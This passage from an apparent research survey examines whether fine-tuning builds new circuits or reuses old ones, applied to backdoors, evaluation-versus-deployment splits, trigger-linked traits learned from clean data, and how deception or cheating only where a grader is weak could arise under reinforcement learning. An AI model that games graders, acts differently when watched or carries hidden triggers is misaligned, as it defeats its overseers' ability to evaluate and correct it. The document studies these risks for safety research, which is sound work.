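If training raises $p$ from 2% to 50%, the model becomes 25 times as likely to solve the problem in a single attempt. But given 256 attempts, the original model would already solve it 99.4% of the time. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites 2025 work by Yue and colleagues in which base models caught up with trained ones when given enough attempts. Other studies in its survey found that base models backtrack and check their work. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adds that training on a stronger model's answers did raise pass@k, which makes sense because those answers can contain steps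 that the student would not have sampled.

Researchers still disagree about how far this holds. Some studies find that reinforcement learning does improve pass@k substantially, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would complete all ten about six times in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would complete all ten 35% of the time, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

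Long training has a similar effect even without separate steps. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 100 times in a million samples. Once rewards have made it common, the model starts to sample variations that it would almost never have produced before. Sampling therefore limits a single update much more than a long run of updates. Curriculum training uses this effect deliberately by starting with easier problems.

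The argument also applies more to the payload than to the link between trigger and payload. Kumar's small model already wrote vulnerable database code about half the time before its backdoor training. If a grader rewarded vulnerable code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, the model would sample both kinds of answer for both years, so reinforcement learning could teach it the condition. Lin and colleagues studied a model whose backdoor came from reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, this usually doesn't happen because the reward doesn't depend on such a cue.

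### Wrapped and enhanced mechanisms

Two early studies compared models before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small transformers whose abilities they controlled. In the main task, the model learned in pretraining to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string, with very few examples of counting "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b", but in some datasets every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

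Models fine-tuned at a low learning rate on such data did roughly that. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new behaviour. Jain and colleagues call the removable part a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability the model still has.

They also retrained models on the original task to see how quickly the old ability returned. In one test, they took a model that wrote short children's stories and fine-tuned it to stop including plot twists. Afterwards, one version included twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control, so the fine-tuned model had evidently kept something that the control lacked.

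However, the wrapper result depends on the shortcut. With a higher learning rate and no fixed relation between the two letters, the model's attention changed and it stopped using the old count. A backdoor also fits the description of a wrapper quite well. In the code example, the old ability is writing code and the wrapper is the switch that depends on the year. The wrapper is small and leaves the old ability intact, but fine-tuning still adds it, so Jain and colleagues' finding is compatible with the view that fine-tuning builds something.

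Prakash and colleagues studied larger models on a task the models had not been fine-tuned for. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, and the model has to name what is in one of them. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that passes along the position of the correct box, which the last heads use to fetch the object. They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, ablating all the others.

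| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

After fine-tuning, the original circuit still accounts for most of the model's performance on the box task, and it performs better than before. But it accounts for less than half of the improvement in the two models trained on arithmetic. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original one. The extra heads might duplicate what the original heads do or add something to it. Training on arithmetic was also unlikely to produce a new mechanism for the box task, since arithmetic problems contain no boxes and the base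 model could already do the task fairly well.

### Do fine-tuned circuits change their connections or only get stronger?

To see what happens when the base model does a task poorly, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. Its accuracy rose from 18% to about 80% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 19% to 93% on finding least common multiples. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit.

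Relative to its size, the set of connections changed two to three times as much as the set of components. Most of the changes were in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits, mainly by reorganising connections.

This result is what we would expect if fine-tuning builds more when there is less to reuse, but the method exaggerates how much is new. In a transformer, every component can already read what earlier components wrote to the residual stream. A "new" connection is one whose importance has risen into the top 5%, so it may have been in use before. Components also tend to change less than connections because of how the circuit is defined. If a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, it can lose half of them and still count as unchanged.

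The starting circuit is also hard to interpret, because it reproduces the behaviour of a model that mostly gets the answers wrong. The later circuit may differ because the model has learned to add, or because the earlier one was doing something other than addition.

Wang and colleagues' two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, come closer to a new multi-step computation. Pythia solved 0.9% of them before fine-tuning and about 60% to 67% afterwards. Of the 100 most important connections in the resulting circuit, 69 were also among the top 100 in a circuit made by merging those for the separate steps. By comparison, the circuits for addition and multiplication shared only 51 of their top 100. This suggests that the model combined skills it used for the single steps, although fine-tuning had also improved those skills.

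Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, reached the opposite conclusion about whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the correct next word is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had mapped the attention heads that perform this task. Some copy the correct name to the output, some suppress it, and some steer attention away from the repeated name.

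Chhabra and colleagues found no new kind of step even after 100 passes through the data. The model's preference for the right name, measured in raw output scores, rose from 3.55 to 26.83. The existing heads performed their functions more strongly, and additional heads began performing the same functions. One head that had served only as a backup became a regular name-copying head.

They then trained the model to give the wrong name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the preference reversed to −11.06. The heads that had copied the right name now favoured the wrong one, and the heads that had held back the right name now held back the wrong one. Training on correct sentences again restored the original roles. Harmful training can therefore work by reversing an existing circuit, at least when the bad behaviour is unconditional. This experiment had no trigger, so the model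 never had to keep both behaviours and switch between them.

The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. When a backup head starts copying names, Chhabra and colleagues interpret this as one more head doing an existing job, whereas Wang and colleagues' method would record new connections. The tasks also differ in how much there was to learn. GPT-2 already named the right person about 98% of the time, so training could increase its confidence but barely improve its accuracy.

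### The same heads before and after assistant training

Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct test of reuse in ordinary post-training. They study chat models' tendency to drop a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The hint might be "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about option B, or an example that gives the wrong answer to the same question.

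To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the same question without the hint. Replacing the eight most effective heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the four kinds of hint. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Heads chosen without using a given kind of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes caused by that kind in the two models tested, so the heads are not specific to one kind of hint. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and the top eight reversed 44%.

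The next experiment tests a head's weights separately from its inputs, which none of the studies of backdoor heads did. Gupta and colleagues replaced the query and output weights of six important heads in a post-trained model with those of the base model, and left the rest of the network unchanged. These weights help determine where a head attends and what it outputs. If post-training had built the habit of following the hint into these weights, the model should have followed it less often. Instead, it did so on 81% to 82% of the test questions, compared with 80% before. In a small Gemma model, the rate fell only from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

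To check that copying weights could have an effect at all, they also tried it where they expected a change. Copying the MLPs of the first two layers from the post-trained model into the base model raised hint-following in chat format from 21% to 57%, and copying the first twelve whole layers raised it to 90%. Much of what post-training changed therefore seems to come before the heads that carry the hint.

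The base models already follow hints when prompted in plain text. On questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly without a hint, the base model followed the hint 75% of the time and the post-trained model 58%. Post-training had seemed to create this behavior because the base model rarely answers correctly in chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a hint to change.

Very little fine-tuning was enough to make the Llama base model follow the hint in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained it for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a hint, and it then followed the hint on 86% to 94% of the test questions. The version trained on the full set of 939,000 examples followed it on 80%. Replacing the outputs of the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Even without fine-tuning, putting eight ordinary chat exchanges before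 the question raised the rate from 22% to 69%.

The chat format acts a little like a trigger here, because a small amount of fine-tuning makes the model behave differently in that format, and the heads behind the unwanted behaviour existed before the fine-tuning. But "activating" the heads may mean little more than getting the model to answer questions in chat format, which any assistant training has to do. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, has to select one behaviour over another that the model can already perform in the same format.

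Later reinforcement learning made the hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons between the last two stages of training. The changes were modest, raising the probability of the wrong option by at most about 12 percentage points. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the two stages' attention patterns in six middle layers, which moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other stage's level. In one of the models, tests on a first set of control layers did not clearly rule out a general disturbance as the cause. Swapping patterns in a second set, which avoided the main layers involved, had little effect.

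Within a narrow setting, these results are good evidence that post-training adjusted an existing mechanism. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training did not build the circuit they identified, since post-training may have changed other parts of the model. The same heads matter much less outside multiple choice. When a user's wrong suggestion changed the model's answer to an open-ended question, replacing the heads' outputs reversed the change in about 16% of cases in Gemma and 7% in Llama.

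### A specialised model with an inherited route

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) studies Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained for computer security, as it decides whether scripts are malicious. Fetterman used 293 pairs of harmful and harmless scripts that contain the same suspicious commands, so the model could not succeed just by spotting a command.

A small group of attention heads in layer 12 accounts for much of the decision. Intervening on four of them removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious", though it changed the final verdict for only 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses the same early head and the same later layer, but depends on a wider group of heads in that layer. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated an inherited route and added new associations between particular commands and the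 verdict. For one command, the association had the opposite sign from Llama's.

Those associations are a closer parallel to a backdoor than the route is. Training made the model's verdict depend on a command's name, though nobody set out to teach it that the name should count in a particular direction. The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a weakness, however, because that model and Foundation-Sec were trained separately from the same Llama base model. Foundation-Sec also had further pretraining on security text before its instruction tuning. A route that both models share probably comes from the base model, but testing the base model would show this more directly.

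*A Fine-Tuning-Installed Routing Subspace Controls Eval vs Deploy Behavior Across Model Families*, by contrast, examines models that fine-tuning has made behave differently in evaluation and deployment. It traces the difference to a few directions in the middle layers, and describes this route as installed by fine-tuning and absent from the base model. Holding the activity in those directions fixed reduced the difference in 11 of 12 combinations of model and behaviour. This fits the pattern in the other studies, where models relied on inherited mechanisms for things they could already do, such as answering questions and classifying scripts. A split between evaluation and deployment is much like a backdoor, so it is more likely to need a new mechanism.

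### Conditional behaviour that nobody wrote into the data

Ordinary training data might create a backdoor by accident. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, come close to showing this, because the payload appears nowhere in their training examples. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned on these lists still answered Michael in English.

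They then added 100,000 lists for other users, written by the same model without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German and never did so for anyone else. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as long produced no German, so extra training steps do not explain the change. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the data, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

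The effect also appeared with other kinds of data. In one experiment, the answers for Michael were bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, and the added answers for other users were current ones. In another, the target examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, hoping the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and not show it elsewhere.

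| Target examples | Behaviour tested with the trigger present | Target examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Speaks as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the grader | Gives broadly misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Under the inoculation prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and the trained model did so 15.7% of the time. The increase did not carry over to an ordinary assistant prompt, where the trained model's rate was 4.5%, but the rate was 9.5% under a prompt that was similar to the inoculation prompt and had not appeared in training.

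Clean data can have this effect because it separates the trigger from the task. When every training example contains both, either could predict the trait. The task takes up most of the prompt, so the smallest change to the model is to link the trait to the task. That link has little effect in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the trait, so adding them leaves only the trigger as a predictor of the trait.

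Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression. With $n_p$ target examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the share of the trait that appears in conversation with the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

$q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the target tasks, from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ is the resistance to connecting the trait with the task, and $c$, which is much larger, is the resistance to connecting the trait with the trigger. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 target examples alone give an $L$ of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. The model does not explain why a very large number of target examples sometimes taught the trait without clean data.

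These experiments are partway between a planted backdoor and an accident. The researchers chose the trigger and attached it to all the target data, but they never showed the model the behaviour it would produce. Something similar could happen when a developer combines data from several sources, each with its own template. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the outputs of several specialised models could pick up an unwanted trait from one of them and show it only on that model's subject.

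They also describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Standard remedies, such as adding harmless data, removed the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. The researchers had chosen the harmful data, but this condition was a by-product of the attempt to fix the model.

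None of this shows that training built a new mechanism for the payload. Qwen could already write German, and its training data included plenty of 19th-century prose. The new part is the link between the payload and a name or a prompt, and Clarke and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to see what form that link takes. The experiment with a single trained vector showed that even a reliable conditional behaviour may need very little new mechanism. The evidence on misalignment also comes from only one small model trained with LoRA, and the reported rates are the highest that each run reached.

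### Could a goal or a habit of deception form in the same way?

The persistence of backdoors is the easiest finding to extend to ordinary post-training. Deceptive behaviour that appears only in situations safety training never covers could survive for the same reason, however it arose. Some planted backdoors also survived reinforcement learning. Clarke and colleagues weaken the objection that a trigger can produce a harmful behaviour only if that behaviour was in the training data.

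The backdoor results are harder to extend to how such a behaviour would arise in ordinary post-training. If a deceptive model and an honest one give identical answers throughout training, they earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning does not favour removing the deception or creating it in the first place. In the backdoor experiments, researchers created the behaviour by supplying examples of the payload. An ordinary model can also simply do the task, and if that already works, training will tend to strengthen it.

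Belrose argued that safety training would also have many more chances to reach a goal than to reach a backdoor triggered by a fixed tag. Deception also requires a multi-step computation, not just a link between a cue and a response. The model has to recognise when it is in training, work out what its developers want to see, and keep a different aim for later. No backdoor study has shown fine-tuning building such a computation from scratch.

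But the model that Hubinger and colleagues started from could already reason deceptively when told to, so training might only have to make a model do so without being told. Gupta and colleagues studied an unwanted habit that an assistant picked up without training that targeted it, and that relies on attention heads the model had before it was trained as an assistant. A deceptive habit could similarly draw on what a model has learned from reading about people who deceive. If so, the risk depends less on whether fine-tuning can build new mechanisms than on whether it can make existing ones operate under the wrong conditions.

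Reinforcement learning could make such a connection if deception sometimes earned more reward than honesty. For example, a grader might catch cheating on some tasks but miss it on others, and the prompts might reveal which tasks are which. A model that sometimes cheats would then be rewarded for cheating only where the grader is weak, and could learn to tell the two kinds of task apart. This avoids the problem of origin, because the two policies no longer earn the same reward. The trigger would also be in the training data, where developers could look for it by comparing the model's behaviour on the two kinds of task.
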